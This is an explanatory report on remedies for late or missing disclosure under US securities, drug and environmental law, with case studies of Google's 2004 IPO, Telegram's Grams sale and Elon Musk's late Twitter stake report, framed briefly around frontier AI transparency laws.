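# Remedies for late or missing disclosure in securities, drug and environmental law, and what they offer frontier AI laws

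## What a remedy for late disclosure has to do

Disclosure laws require companies and public bodies to publish information they might prefer to withhold or delay. Many of these laws require publication before a sale, a product's launch or the start of a building project, or within a set number of days after an event. A remedy is a legal consequence of breaking such a duty, such as a refund order or a fine.

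Timing matters because most of these documents exist to inform a particular decision. A share buyer who gets the prospectus a month after paying can no longer use it to decide whether to buy. Residents who first read a road's environmental study after the road opens can no longer use it to influence whether the road is built. Later buyers can still read a late document, and outsiders can still check it. But a remedy that only gets the document published does not change the decision already made, and it gives other companies little reason to publish on time.

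### Three rules about timing

US law has strict timing rules for securities, drugs and federal environmental decisions. Under section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Prohibitions relating to interstate commerce and the mails*), unless an exemption applies, nobody may offer a security before the issuer has filed a registration statement, or sell it until that statement is in effect. The registration statement is a long disclosure document about the company and the offering, and it includes the prospectus that goes to investors. *Federal Securities Law* (Hazen, 2011), a guide for federal judges, explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the filing for completeness, not accuracy. The SEC also doesn't judge whether the shares are a good investment. Many states already did that in 1933, but Congress chose to require disclosure instead.

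Drug law goes further, because the U.S. Code prohibits anyone from shipping a new drug in interstate commerce until an approval is in effect. An application for a wholly new drug must include full reports of the studies on whether the drug is safe and effective. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads these reports and can refuse approval.

The environmental rule binds U.S. federal agencies. The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (as amended to 2025), or NEPA, requires a detailed statement on any major federal action that significantly affects the environment. The agency must make this environmental impact statement public and keep it with the proposal throughout its own review. Private projects are covered when they need a federal permit. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a recreational permit in a national forest, the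 Forest Service had to prepare the statement before deciding on the permit. An agency that has done the study may still approve a harmful project, because the act forbids uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones, in the Court's view as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025).

California's SB 53 has a similar timing rule for frontier AI models, the most advanced ones. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model.

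### Late, missing and false

A disclosure is late if it appears after the deadline and missing if it never appears. On the day after the deadline nobody can tell the two apart, and the law usually treats them as the same breach. But the motives can differ, because a company that publishes late only gains time, while one that never publishes also saves the cost of the work and keeps any bad news to itself. A remedy can fix one problem without fixing the other, as the arithmetic of cure periods below shows.

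This report does not cover false disclosure, which has its own law of fraud and misstatement. Lawsuits often involve both false disclosure and late or missing disclosure, however. Ongkaruck Sripetch, whose case reached the Supreme Court in 2026, had promoted and then dumped the shares of penny-stock companies. The SEC charged him with six counts of fraud and one count of selling unregistered securities, and only the last count concerns missing disclosure.

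### The kinds of remedy

A hold blocks the act until the disclosure is complete. The SEC can issue a stop order or a refusal order against a deficient registration statement, and the FDA can withhold approval of a drug. A cooling-off period is a milder hold in which the issuer delays an offering, by choice or at the regulator's request, so that improper publicity fades before sales begin.

Once the act has happened, the law can try to reverse it. Rescission undoes a sale by letting the buyer return what was bought and get the price back with interest. A court can cancel a flawed government approval, which is called vacatur. It can also send the decision back to the agency for repair while the approval stays in force, which is called remand without vacatur.

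Other remedies take money from the violator without undoing the act. Disgorgement is an order to give up the profit made by breaking the law. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) that the SEC can obtain it without proving that investors lost money. This matters for late disclosure because a buyer who never saw a prospectus has no loss to show if the shares then rose. The Court did not decide whether disgorgement is also available for breaches that invade no legally protected interest of investors, and a defendant whose only fault was a late filing might well argue that it is not. The SEC's orders for disgorgement and interest came to $10.8 billion in fiscal 2025, according to *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026), though a single long-running case accounted for much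 of it.

A civil penalty is a fine, set per violation or per day, paid to the government without a criminal conviction. As the Court recounts in *Sripetch*, the SEC began in the 1930s with one statutory remedy, an injunction against future violations, and Congress added civil penalties in 1990.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a preliminary injunction applies while the case is pending. It can serve as a hold if it comes early enough, and it can also compel publication of a missing document. Courts grant it only if the party requesting it meets a demanding test.

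Public notice imposes no direct penalty on the violator. The standard example is the FDA's warning letter, a published letter that states violations and asks for correction. A court's declaration that an agency broke the law, with no further order, is similar. Loss of a privilege is a harsher remedy because it takes away something the violator wants from the government, such as a grant or a faster route to market.

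Prosecution is the most severe remedy. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Sripetch received a 21-month prison sentence in a separate criminal case, after admitting one count of selling securities without registration. Since he had also run pump-and-dump schemes, his sentence is a poor guide to what someone who disclosed late but honestly would face.

### When delay pays

Economists have a simple model of when a penalty deters. It goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century and, in its modern form, to Gary Becker in 1968. As Polinsky and Shavell (2008) set it out in *law, public enforcement of*, a person who considers breaking a rule weighs the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Applied to a deadline, delay pays when

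G > p × F

where G is the gain from being late, p the probability of a penalty and F its size.

Suppose a company must publish a safety report before it launches a product. The product is ready, but the report needs another 20 days. Each day of earlier launch is worth $100,000, so launching without the report gains $2 million. The fine is $5 million. If the regulator learns of 95% of breaches, acts on 40% of those, and wins 80% of its cases, the chance of a fine is about 30% and the expected fine is about $1.5 million. Launching without the report therefore has an expected gain of about $500,000. To remove that gain, the legislature would have to raise the fine above roughly $6.7 million, or the regulator would have to raise the chance of a fine above 40%.

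Nearly all the room to raise p in this example lies in the regulator's willingness to act, which is typical of disclosure duties. Anyone who knows the deadline can see that a required document is late, unless the duty is triggered by a fact that only the discloser knows. Hiring more investigators would therefore raise p less than it does in most fields of law, where offenders often have to be found first.

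Taking back the profit is not enough either. If disgorgement of the $2 million were the only remedy, at the same 30% chance, the company would expect to lose $600,000 and keep $1.4 million. Whenever the chance is below 100%, a remedy equal to the gain leaves lateness profitable on average. Disgorgement does help when added to a fine. With a $5 million fine, the company would face a 30% chance of losing $7 million, an expected loss of $2.1 million, which is just over the gain.

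The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notice *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005) states the agency's policy that a civil penalty should at least recapture what the violator gained. On the model above, a penalty equal to that gain is the minimum, and it deters by itself only if every violator pays. In the same year, a panel of the EPA Science Advisory Board drew the agency's attention to the economic theory of optimal penalties, which assumes that offenders respond to the probability of detection as well as the severity of punishment.

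Mistakes weaken deterrence further. Suppose that, among the companies a regulator pursues, a guilty one escapes with probability a and an innocent one has to pay with probability c. A company then gains from breaking the rule when G > (1 − a − c) × p × F. The risk of paying while innocent weakens deterrence because it reduces what a company gains by complying. There is little room for error in deciding whether a document appeared by a certain date, but there can be much more in deciding whether the duty applied at all.

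The form of the fine also matters, because a flat $5 million is the same on the first late day as on the five-hundredth. It gives a company that is already late no further reason to hurry. A daily fine provides what Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence, the extra sanction that discourages a worse violation. In the example, the company gains $100,000 from each late day, so at a 30% chance of enforcement the fine would have to exceed about $333,000 a day to make delay unprofitable.

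A cure period lets a violator avoid the penalty by complying within a set time after a notice. If the law adds a cure period of 30 days, the company can launch, receive a notice the next morning, finish its report on day 20 and owe nothing. Its expected penalty drops from $1.5 million to zero, and a larger fine or a more active regulator would not change that. If there is a 10% chance that the company also misses the cure deadline, the expected penalty under the flat fine is $150,000, still far below the gain. The company can therefore be late without penalty for as long as the regulator takes to send a notice, plus 30 days. A cure period still works against missing disclosure, because a company that never meant to publish has a reason to do so once the notice arrives, although its report will be late.

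This analysis assumes a company that calculates and cares only about money. Some companies miss deadlines through neglect, and others publish on time to protect their reputation even when delay would be more profitable. A smaller penalty would also deter a risk-averse company. The condition is most useful for identifying remedies too weak to deter even a company that takes them seriously.

### Four questions to ask of any remedy

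*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell 1993) sorts methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, the stage at which enforcement happens, and who enforces. Adding the deterrence condition gives four questions for comparing remedies across fields: who can start the remedy, whether it is automatic or discretionary, whether it arrives while the act can still be undone, and how its size compares with the gain from the violation.

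Shavell (2003) argues in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* that private parties should start enforcement when they already know who the violator is, because the state then need not spend money finding out. Late disclosure fits that description well. The obstacle is usually standing, the requirement that a person suing show an injury that the court's order could repair, because a missing document often harms many people slightly rather than anyone in particular.

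A legislature can also give only one side the right to sue. NEPA's only provision for suits lets a project's sponsor go to court when an agency misses the deadline for a study, normally two years for an impact statement. When conservation groups tried to join the mining company Signal Peak Energy's suit under that provision, the court refused to let them. Opponents of a project have to rely on the general statute for challenging federal agencies. They rarely use it. The Congressional Research Service reports that fewer than 1% of the actions subject to NEPA have been litigated. That figure understates the risk for a large project, because about 95% of those actions are routine ones that need no individual study.

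Whether a remedy is automatic often depends on what happens if officials do nothing. If the FDA does nothing, shipping an unapproved drug remains an offence under the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts*. A registration statement, by contrast, takes effect 20 days after filing unless something stops it. Hazen notes that the SEC seldom issues a formal order. It sends a letter of comment instead, and the issuer usually files an amendment that delays the effective date until it has fixed the problems. Fines, injunctions and prosecutions all need somebody to decide to pursue them, and each decision required lowers p.

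The question about undoing is one of timing. Shavell distinguishes intervention before an act, after the act, and after harm. He favours prevention where sanctions are weak. For example, if people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, it is better to fence it off. He also shows why a penalty for the act itself can deter more people than one that waits for harm. Suppose a person gains 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. Liability for the harm deters only a person with at least 500 to lose, while a certain penalty for the act deters anyone with 50. Penalties for the act also suit late disclosure because nobody can prove what readers would have done with a document they did not have. Courts are also slow. The SEC's case against Sripetch dates from 2020, and the parties were still disputing disgorgement in 2026. A dispute over money can wait that long, but a decision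 about a half-built pipeline generally has to come sooner.

The size of the penalty is often the hardest requirement to measure, though it is the easiest to state. Polinsky and Shavell's optimal fine equals the harm divided by the probability that the violator has to pay the fine, so a violator whose gain exceeds the harm still has reason to go ahead. A legislature that wants every report on time has to base the fine on the violator's gain instead. The EPA can often calculate that gain. Its BEN model, one of the tools in EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models*, calculates what a violator saved by delaying or avoiding pollution controls, using the cost of compliance and the dates of violation, compliance and payment. This works well when the gain comes from postponed spending. The value of reaching the market three weeks before a competitor is much harder to calculate, and a legislature that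 writes a fixed maximum fine into a statute has to guess that value years in advance.

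## Selling before registration: Google in 2004 and Telegram in 2020

Securities law lets buyers enforce a company's duty to disclose. If a company sells shares without the required registration, the buyer can return them and demand the money back. The SEC can also delay an offering before anyone has paid. Google faced both remedies in 2004, the first over stock options for its staff and the second over a magazine interview. In 2020 the messaging company Telegram had to return more than $1.2 billion to investors after a court stopped it from delivering a new digital currency.

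### The buyer's right to a refund

Section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act makes anyone who offers or sells a security in breach of section 5 liable to the person who buys it from them. The buyer doesn't have to prove that the seller was dishonest or careless, or that a prospectus would have changed the decision to buy. *Rescission Offers Under Regulation D* (Robbins, 2013) explains that the buyer recovers the purchase price plus interest, less any distributions received on the security. A buyer who has already sold the security at a loss can claim damages instead.

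The right lasts one year. The year starts at the violation if the seller failed to register, so a buyer who learns of the failure in the thirteenth month is too late. If the prospectus was false, the year starts when the buyer discovers the falsehood or should have discovered it.

The right covers early offers as well as early sales. Lawyers use the term gun-jumping for offering or promoting securities before the law allows it. H2O's *Gun Jumping* (2025), a chapter of an online law casebook, gives the example of someone who boasts about what a truck can tow, which is an attempt to raise your interest even if they never ask you to buy it. The SEC calls doing this with securities "conditioning the market" and treats it as an offer. A chief executive who praises the company to a reporter before filing may therefore have made an illegal offer, and people who later buy in the offering may be able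 to claim their money back.

Langevoort and Thompson (2013), in *IPOs and the Slow Death of Section 5*, describe the compromise, reached by Congress in 1954, that governs the period between filing and effectiveness. During that period, sellers may make offers orally, but the prospectus is the only written offer allowed. An interview given before filing and printed afterwards can therefore break the rules twice, first as an offer made before filing and then as a written offer outside the prospectus.

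The refund right covers only people who bought in the offering, because investors can use it only against the seller who broke the rule. As Langevoort and Thompson explain, investors who get no shares in an initial public offering (IPO) often buy them on the exchange soon afterwards, from people who did. These later buyers have no refund claim, even if the same interview drew them in.

### How the SEC holds up an offering

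A registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing, but companies usually give this up. The cover of Google's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004) has a standard clause that keeps delaying the effective date until the SEC sets one. Companies want to set the price at the last moment and start selling at once, which they can't plan around a fixed 20-day wait, so they ask the SEC to declare the statement effective on the day they choose.

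This reverses the default, so the company can't sell if SEC staff do nothing, and the staff don't need to prove a violation to keep it waiting. Langevoort and Thompson cite a 1945 policy under which the SEC openly used this power, refusing to bring forward the effective date if an inaccurate preliminary prospectus had circulated without being corrected.

The formal alternative is a stop order, which suspends a registration statement that contains a false statement or omits something material. The SEC must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A stop order is poorly suited to publicity such as a magazine interview, because the registration statement itself may be accurate. The staff prefer a cooling-off period in such cases. Brian Lane, a former director of the SEC division that reviews these filings, told Business Recorder that the agency imposes cooling-off periods to counter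 hype.

### Salesforce waited and Google did not

Salesforce, a business software company, had a registration statement pending when the New York Times ran a long article about it on 9 May 2004. The chief executive, Marc Benioff, had told the reporter that the SEC prohibited him from hyping the IPO, and then discussed the software business and his competitors, according to *Renewed Gun-Jumping with the Return* (2004), a post on a website for securities lawyers. In its *Amendment #7 to Form S-1* (2004), Salesforce conceded that the reporter had spent most of a day with Benioff and that a long article was therefore to be expected.

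Salesforce stopped its offering on 13 May, by mutual agreement with SEC staff, according to the same post. It waited for the effect of the article to fade and sold its shares in late June. It warned investors that for a year it might have to buy the shares back at the original price if a court found gun-jumping.

The six-week wait does not seem to have hurt Salesforce. In April its *Prospectus* (2004) gave an expected price of $7.50 to $8.50 a share. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, the shares sold at $11.00 and reached $17.20 on the first day of trading. At $11.00, ten million shares brought in $110 million, compared with at most $85 million at the price expected in April. The increase can't be credited to the delay, and in a falling market the same wait could have made the offering fail. What a cooling-off period costs a company depends on how the market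 moves in the meantime.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave Playboy an interview in April 2004, shortly before Google filed its registration statement on 29 April. The interview ran in the magazine's September issue, which came out in August, just before Google was due to take bids for its shares. CBS News reported that brokerages began accepting bids on schedule. Google still needed the SEC to approve its registration statement, and a former SEC attorney predicted that the interview would complicate the approval.

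Google did not wait for the publicity to fade. It reprinted the whole interview as an appendix to the prospectus. In Google's *Amendment No. 9 to Form S-1* (2004) it also corrected three of the article's claims:

- Gmail no longer had 200 times the storage of its main competitors, who had substantially narrowed the gap.
- Google had about 2,292 employees, not about 1,000.
- The figure of 65 million people using the search engine each day was, Google believed, a monthly count of visitors in the United States.

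Press reports at the time attributed the reprinting to SEC staff, who had previously asked companies to include only statements that might affect an investment decision. Reprinting the interview in the registration statement made Google liable for any false statements the founders had made in it, and let bidders read it alongside the risks that the magazine had left out. But reprinting it could not make an early offer lawful after the fact. Google denied any violation and said it would contest claims vigorously. It also warned that, for a year after any violation, it might have to repurchase the shares sold in the offering at the original price plus interest.

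The registration statement took effect on 19 August. In January 2005 the SEC confirmed that it would take no enforcement action over the article. A company planning an interview that summer could hardly have predicted whether it would face a six-week delay or an extra appendix.

### What a refund would have been worth

Google (2004) announced the sale of 19,605,052 shares at $85.00 each, or about $1.67 billion in total. If a court had held that the interview was an illegal offer, a buyer could have claimed a refund of the price plus interest, minus any dividends. Federal law fixes no interest rate, but at California's rate of 7% a year, a buyer who claimed on 26 April 2005, 250 days after trading began, would have been owed $4.08 a share in interest. Google paid no dividends, so the refund would have been $89.08 a share.

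If the shares had fallen to $50 by then, the buyer would have returned a share worth $50 and received $89.08, a gain of $39.08. If every buyer had done the same, the net cost to the sellers would have been about $766 million.

The shares rose, closing at $100.30 on the first day, according to Fortune (2024). Google's *Form S-8/S-3* (2005) gives a price of $218.75 on 26 April 2005, so a buyer who claimed the refund that day would have received about $130 a share less than by selling at that price. Reuters reported that the shares had reached $317.80 by July.

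In general, if R is the refund (price plus interest, less income received) and S is the current share price, the right is worth

max(0, R − S)

to the buyer. This is the payoff of a put option, a contract that lets its holder sell at a fixed price. After a rise it is worth nothing. The conduct is identical in both cases, and so is the missing information, yet the seller owes hundreds of millions of dollars in one and nothing in the other.

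Nobody knows in advance which case will occur, so the threat can still deter the company somewhat when it decides whether to give the interview. The Black-Scholes formula, the standard way to price options, gives a rough estimate of the expected cost. Google was then assuming a volatility of 75% when it valued its own employee options. With that figure and an interest rate of 2.2%, a one-year right to sell a share back for $85 plus 7% is worth about $27, or around $540 million across the whole offering. If there was a 10% chance that a court would find a violation, the expected cost was about $54 million, which is a lot for a magazine interview. But people taking a company public tend to be convinced that its shares will rise, and they would put the figure far lower.

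### The stock options Google never registered

Google's other breach involved stock options for its staff. Rule 701, an SEC exemption, let private companies grant options to employees without registering them, but a company that granted more than $5 million worth in 12 months had to give the recipients detailed financial statements. Google exceeded that amount and did not provide the statements.

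The SEC described how this happened in its order *Google, Inc. and David C. Drummond* (2005). Google noticed in September 2002 that it was approaching the limit, and stopped granting options for a time. It considered disclosure a strategic disadvantage because financial statements given to employees could reach competitors. In January 2003 its general counsel, David Drummond, concluded with other lawyers that different exemptions would cover some of the grants. He also reasoned that if this analysis was wrong, Google could offer the option holders rescission. Google resumed the grants, issuing about $49 million worth of options in 2003 and another $33 million in the first four months of 2004.

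Google gave a slightly more sympathetic account in its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for mid-2004. It explained that it had considered ending the grants, or becoming a reporting company with public accounts, and had rejected both as bad for the business. It chose to rely on the exemption for private placements although it knew that the exemption might not apply. Google settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. On either account, it knew that its legal position was doubtful and had a commercial reason to keep its finances private.

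On 4 August 2004 Google offered to buy back 23,240,668 shares from 1,105 current and former employees and consultants at the prices they had paid, plus interest. It also offered to buy back the unexercised options of 301 people at 20% of the exercise price. In the filing's example, a Californian who had bought 1,000 shares at $4.00 in September 2003 would receive $4,000 plus $280 in interest.

Two weeks later those 1,000 shares were worth $85,000 at the IPO price, so hardly anyone had a reason to accept. *Demystifying Google's Rescission Offer*, an August 2004 post on the same securities lawyers' website, said that people who accepted would be "out of their minds". Google had put its cost at $25.9 million if everyone accepted.

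Unlike a plain refund, a rescission offer can also give investors the information they were missing. Robbins explains that the SEC treats it as a new offer to sell, because the holder must decide whether to keep the security or return it. The company must therefore register the offer unless an exemption applies. As a result, Google's staff got the financial statements they should have had earlier and a second chance to decide. In form, this is close to an ideal remedy for late disclosure, but it failed here because the share price had already made the choice obvious.

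A rescission offer doesn't reliably end the company's liability. In most states, a buyer who lets a proper offer lapse for 30 days can no longer sue under the state's securities law. Federal law has no such provision, and it voids any agreement to waive its protections. Robbins reports that SEC staff think the federal right survives a rescission offer, while some courts have suggested that a buyer who turned one down can't later seek the same relief. If those courts are right, a company that makes the offer while its shares are high avoids the risk of having to give refunds if they fall later.

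The SEC stated in its order that the rescission offer did not cure the violation, but it only ordered Google and Drummond to commit no further violations, taking their cooperation into account. At that time, the SEC had to go to court to get a civil penalty against a company like Google, and it chose not to. Google benefited from keeping its accounts from competitors for more than a year and paid no fine, so the penalty in the deterrence condition was close to zero.

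### Telegram and an order that came before delivery

Telegram began raising money in January 2018 to build a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, with its own currency called Grams. It sold contracts under which buyers paid at once and would receive their Grams when the blockchain launched. Baker McKenzie (2020) gives the total as $1.7 billion from 175 firms and wealthy individuals. Each buyer declared that it was buying for investment and did not intend to distribute the Grams. These declarations were meant to keep the sale within the exemptions for private offerings.

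The SEC saw the private sale as the first stage of a public one. Once the buyers received their Grams, they could resell them to anyone, and those people would have no registration statement to read. On 11 October 2019 the SEC (2019) announced that it had obtained a temporary restraining order. On 24 March 2020 Judge P. Kevin Castel in New York issued a preliminary injunction against distributing the Grams. He found that the SEC had a "substantial likelihood of success" in proving that Telegram had broken the securities laws, as WilmerHale's *Court Sides with SEC in Blocking Distribution of Telegram's Grams* (2020) reports.

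Telegram gave up the project in May and settled in June. According to the SEC's *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty* (2020), there were 171 initial purchasers, slightly fewer than in Baker McKenzie's count. The judgment ordered disgorgement of $1.224 billion, with credit for whatever Telegram repaid those purchasers. The civil penalty of $18.5 million was about 1% of the money raised, so on these figures it was minor compared with losing the currency.

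The order worked because it came after buyers had paid but before Telegram delivered the Grams. The public had not yet bought any, so the SEC had to deal with fewer than 200 known buyers who held written contracts. A few months after a launch, the SEC would have had to find an unknown number of people trading under pseudonyms.

But even this early order did not return all the buyers' money, since the $1.224 billion was about 72% of what Telegram had raised. Under section 12(a)(1) a buyer could have claimed the full price with interest, but only within a year of the sale. For someone who paid in early 2018, that year had ended months before the SEC went to court. The SEC had that much time only because Telegram left a long gap between taking the money and delivering the Grams. In an ordinary share offering the gap is a few days.

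Two smaller cases show how a refund remedy works once buyers have received what they paid for. Airfox and Paragon sold digital tokens to the public in 2017, raising about $15 million and $12 million respectively, and had already delivered them when the SEC settled with both companies in November 2018. Each company agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty, register its tokens and tell buyers that they could claim their money back. The token market had slumped by then, so these buyers generally had a better reason to claim than Google's staff did. But they had to file a claim, and the company had to have the money to pay it. Paragon filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and buyers with refund claims against an insolvent company have to share what is left with its other creditors.

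Section 5 requires registration only for securities, so if a token isn't one, neither the refund nor the injunction is available. In 2025 the SEC took a much narrower view of which tokens are securities. It dropped its case against the crypto exchange Coinbase in February, and in July its chairman, Paul Atkins, said that most crypto assets are not securities. Sales like Telegram's may still be covered, since a contract to fund a network that doesn't yet exist can be a security even if the finished token isn't. The remedies in the statute have not changed, but the SEC is now less likely to use them against token sellers.

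### Is a refund too harsh for a small slip?

Companies and their lawyers have long complained that the refund right punishes trivial breaches too heavily, and Google's interview supports their complaint. Its known errors were an outdated storage comparison, an old headcount and a mix-up between months and days, and Google corrected all of them before the sale. But by giving the interview, the founders had in principle exposed the sellers to refunding the entire $1.67 billion.

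A threat of that size also discourages companies from sharing useful information. Business Recorder noted that many companies refuse all interviews before an IPO. Primack (2011), in *It's time to kill the IPO quiet period*, argues that rules written to protect investors now keep them uninformed. He points to the uproar when the chairman of Groupon, an online coupon company that was losing money, predicted before its IPO that it would be "wildly profitable". That example also supports the rule, which was written to stop such remarks.

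Defenders of the rule can reply that it is milder in practice, because SEC staff usually respond to a premature interview with a delay, an added warning or a reprint, and the refund right expires after a year. Langevoort and Thompson also describe how in 2005 the SEC created broad exemptions for communications before a sale, and how in 2012 Congress loosened the rules again for most IPOs. They doubt that the threat of lawsuits over false statements can replace the protection investors lost, though they don't want the old restrictions back.

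The one-year limit is a solid answer because it binds everybody, but the leniency of SEC staff is a weaker one because it doesn't bind buyers. If Google's shares had fallen to $50, any buyer in the offering could have sued over the interview, and many probably would have, with $39 a share at stake.

The more serious flaw is that the refund grows with the amount sold, not with how bad the breach was. Google's interview put $1.67 billion at risk. Google also kept granting options without the required accounts, knowing that the law might demand them, but this put at most $25.9 million at risk, about a sixty-fourth as much. The staff's leniency did not correct this mismatch, because the SEC did not fine Google for either breach.

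## Elon Musk's late report of his Twitter stake

In 2022 Elon Musk reported his stake in Twitter eleven days after the deadline. The SEC estimated that the delay saved him at least $150 million, because he kept buying shares from people who did not know about his stake. In July 2026 a judge approved a settlement that requires his trust to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

### The 5% rule and the missed deadline

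Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report it publicly. Congress added this requirement in 1968 so that investors would know when someone was building a stake large enough to influence control of the company. In 2022 the report was due within ten days. An investor who wants influence files Schedule 13D and must disclose any plans for the company, while a passive investor can file the shorter Schedule 13G. The SEC does not have to show that a late filer meant to be late.

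According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Musk's wealth manager told a broker on 31 January 2022 to start buying Twitter shares but to keep the stake within 5% of the company. In late February the broker repeatedly suggested getting legal advice about the reporting duty. Neither Musk nor the manager did so in February or March. On about 8 March the manager, on Musk's instructions, told the broker to go past 5%.

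Musk crossed the threshold on 14 March, so his report was due on 24 March. On 27 March he privately told a Twitter director that he owned at least 7%. The manager consulted a lawyer on 1 April, and Musk filed on Monday 4 April, before trading began. Twitter's shares closed that day at $49.97, up more than 27% from Friday's close of $39.31.

Some of Musk's undisclosed buying was legal, because he did not have to report his stake between 14 and 24 March, when it rose from 5% to more than 7%. In 2023 the SEC shortened the reporting deadline to five business days, which in his case would have ended on 21 March.

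### How the SEC reached $150 million

The complaint gives no formula for the $150 million, but its reasoning implies one. For each day's purchases after the deadline, the saving is

q × (P − p)

where q is the number of shares bought, p the average price paid and P the price the shares would have had if Musk had reported on time. The complaint lists five days of purchases. Using the closing price on 4 April as P gives these figures:

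| Date (2022) | Shares bought | Average price paid | Saving if P is $49.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 3.5 million | $38.20 | $41 million |
| 28 March | 2.6 million | $38.77 | $29 million |
| 29 March | 2.9 million | $40.30 | $28 million |
| 31 March | 2.0 million | $38.82 | $22 million |
| 1 April | 2.2 million | $39.34 | $23 million |
| Total | 13.2 million | $39.06 | $144 million |

The share counts are rounded, and a P of about $50.40 would bring the total to $150 million, so the estimate is plausible under the SEC's assumptions.

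P is unobservable. In *Notice of Defendant's Motion to Strike and Dismiss*, Musk's lawyers (Concannon, Frank and Spiro, 2025) objected that the market was reacting on 4 April to a stake of more than 9%, while a report on 24 March would have shown a smaller one. They added that the SEC had not shown that Musk would have kept buying at a higher price. The first objection could reduce the figure a good deal. If a timely report had moved the price only half as far, the saving would have been about $74 million. The second is less persuasive in hindsight, because Musk bought the whole company that October at $54.20 a share, so any shares he had passed up in March would have cost him more.

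### Musk's defences

The SEC sued Musk on 14 January 2025, six days before President Trump took office. It asked for disgorgement with interest, a civil penalty and an injunction against future violations. In August Musk asked the court to dismiss the case. In October the judge refused a separate request to move it to Texas.

Musk's lawyers argued that section 13(d) violates the First Amendment by forcing investors to reveal their intentions. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan disagreed in February 2026, concluding that "the balance Congress struck" in the section is constitutional (quoted in Ervine 2026, *SEC v. Musk*). The lawyers also called the deadline too vague, because the rule said "ten days" without specifying calendar or business days. Counting business days would have moved the deadline to 28 March, but the judge pointed out that Musk missed that date too (InvestmentNews, *Judge rejects Musk's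 bid to dismiss SEC Twitter disclosure case*). Meeting the later deadline would still have roughly halved the saving, since he had bought more than six million of the shares by then.

Musk had more facts to support his claim of selective enforcement. He had mocked the SEC for years, and his lawyers argued that it had never before sought disgorgement for a late ownership report without alleging deliberate misconduct or harm to investors. But the SEC alleged such harm here, and probably few other late filers have bought $500 million of shares after their deadline. The judge found that Musk had not yet offered enough evidence. She also rejected an argument that the law unlawfully limits the president's power to dismiss SEC commissioners, partly because the briefing on it was inadequate.

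The request for an injunction was weaker, because once a late report is public, a court needs some reason to expect another violation. In *Rondeau v. Mosinee Paper Corp.* (1975), another case about a late section 13(d) report, the Supreme Court refused an injunction against a shareholder who had since filed. Musk's lawyers relied heavily on that case.

In March 2026 the court also denied the SEC an early win, as Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Denied Early Win Against Musk In Twitter Case*. The SEC's $150 million claim was still pending.

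### Could the SEC have taken the saving back?

Disgorgement fits this breach well because it would take the money Musk saved by reporting late. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court limited disgorgement to the wrongdoer's net profits and required the SEC to seek it for the benefit of victims. Musk's lawyers argued that he had made no profit, since he had only paid less for the shares and never sold them. They also argued that the people who sold to him had lost nothing in the legal sense, and that only a deliberate wrongdoer should have to give up such a gain.

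The SEC had a precedent in *SEC v. First City Financial Corp.* (1989), in which the federal appeals court in Washington approved disgorgement for a late section 13(d) report. However, the buyers in that case had broken the rule deliberately and sold their shares at a profit, so the court could compare two actual prices.

In *Sripetch*, decided on 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that disgorgement requires proof that investors lost money. Cadigan and colleagues explain that appeals courts had disagreed, with the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requiring such proof and the First and Ninth Circuits not requiring it. The Supreme Court relied on an old principle of equity, which Faegre Drinker (2026) summarises as allowing disgorgement when a wrongdoer has infringed someone else's legally protected rights.

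This would have helped the SEC only modestly against Musk, because people who sold at about $39 a few days before the price reached $50 had a fairly obvious loss.

According to Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case*, the SEC accepted in *Sripetch* that disgorgement covers only net profits caused by the violation. It would therefore still have had to defend its estimate of P and persuade a court that a saving counts as a profit, although $150 million not spent is worth as much as $150 million earned. Bradley's *The SEC's Disgorgement Power Stays Broad (for Now)* (2026) explains that Justice Clarence Thomas's separate opinion raised the question of whether defendants are entitled to a jury. Jury trials would make disgorgement slower and more expensive to obtain.

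Even full disgorgement would not have compensated everyone who sold Twitter shares at prices that did not reflect Musk's stake. It would have covered only what he saved on the shares he bought, and other people sold to other buyers on the same days.

The sellers have no refund right like the one Google's buyers had. Kramer Levin's *New York District Court Holds Late 13D Filing Can Lead to Private Damages* explains that section 13(d) gives investors no right to sue for damages. A New York judge did let former Twitter shareholders proceed with a case against Musk under the general ban on securities fraud, but they have to prove intent to deceive, which the SEC does not have to prove.

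### A penalty of 1%

The SEC gave up its claim for the $150 million on 4 May 2026, a month before *Sripetch*. Its *Amended Complaint* (2026) added Musk's revocable trust as a defendant and left out the estimate and the request for disgorgement. *Elon Musk's judge has 'significant misgivings' about $1.5 million Twitter settlement* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the SEC filed the amended complaint three minutes before the two sides asked the judge to approve their settlement.

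Under the deal, the trust pays $1.5 million and accepts an injunction against violating section 13(d). It neither admits nor denies the allegations, and the SEC drops the case against Musk personally. Musk is the trust's only trustee and beneficiary, and the SEC valued the trust at more than $180 billion.

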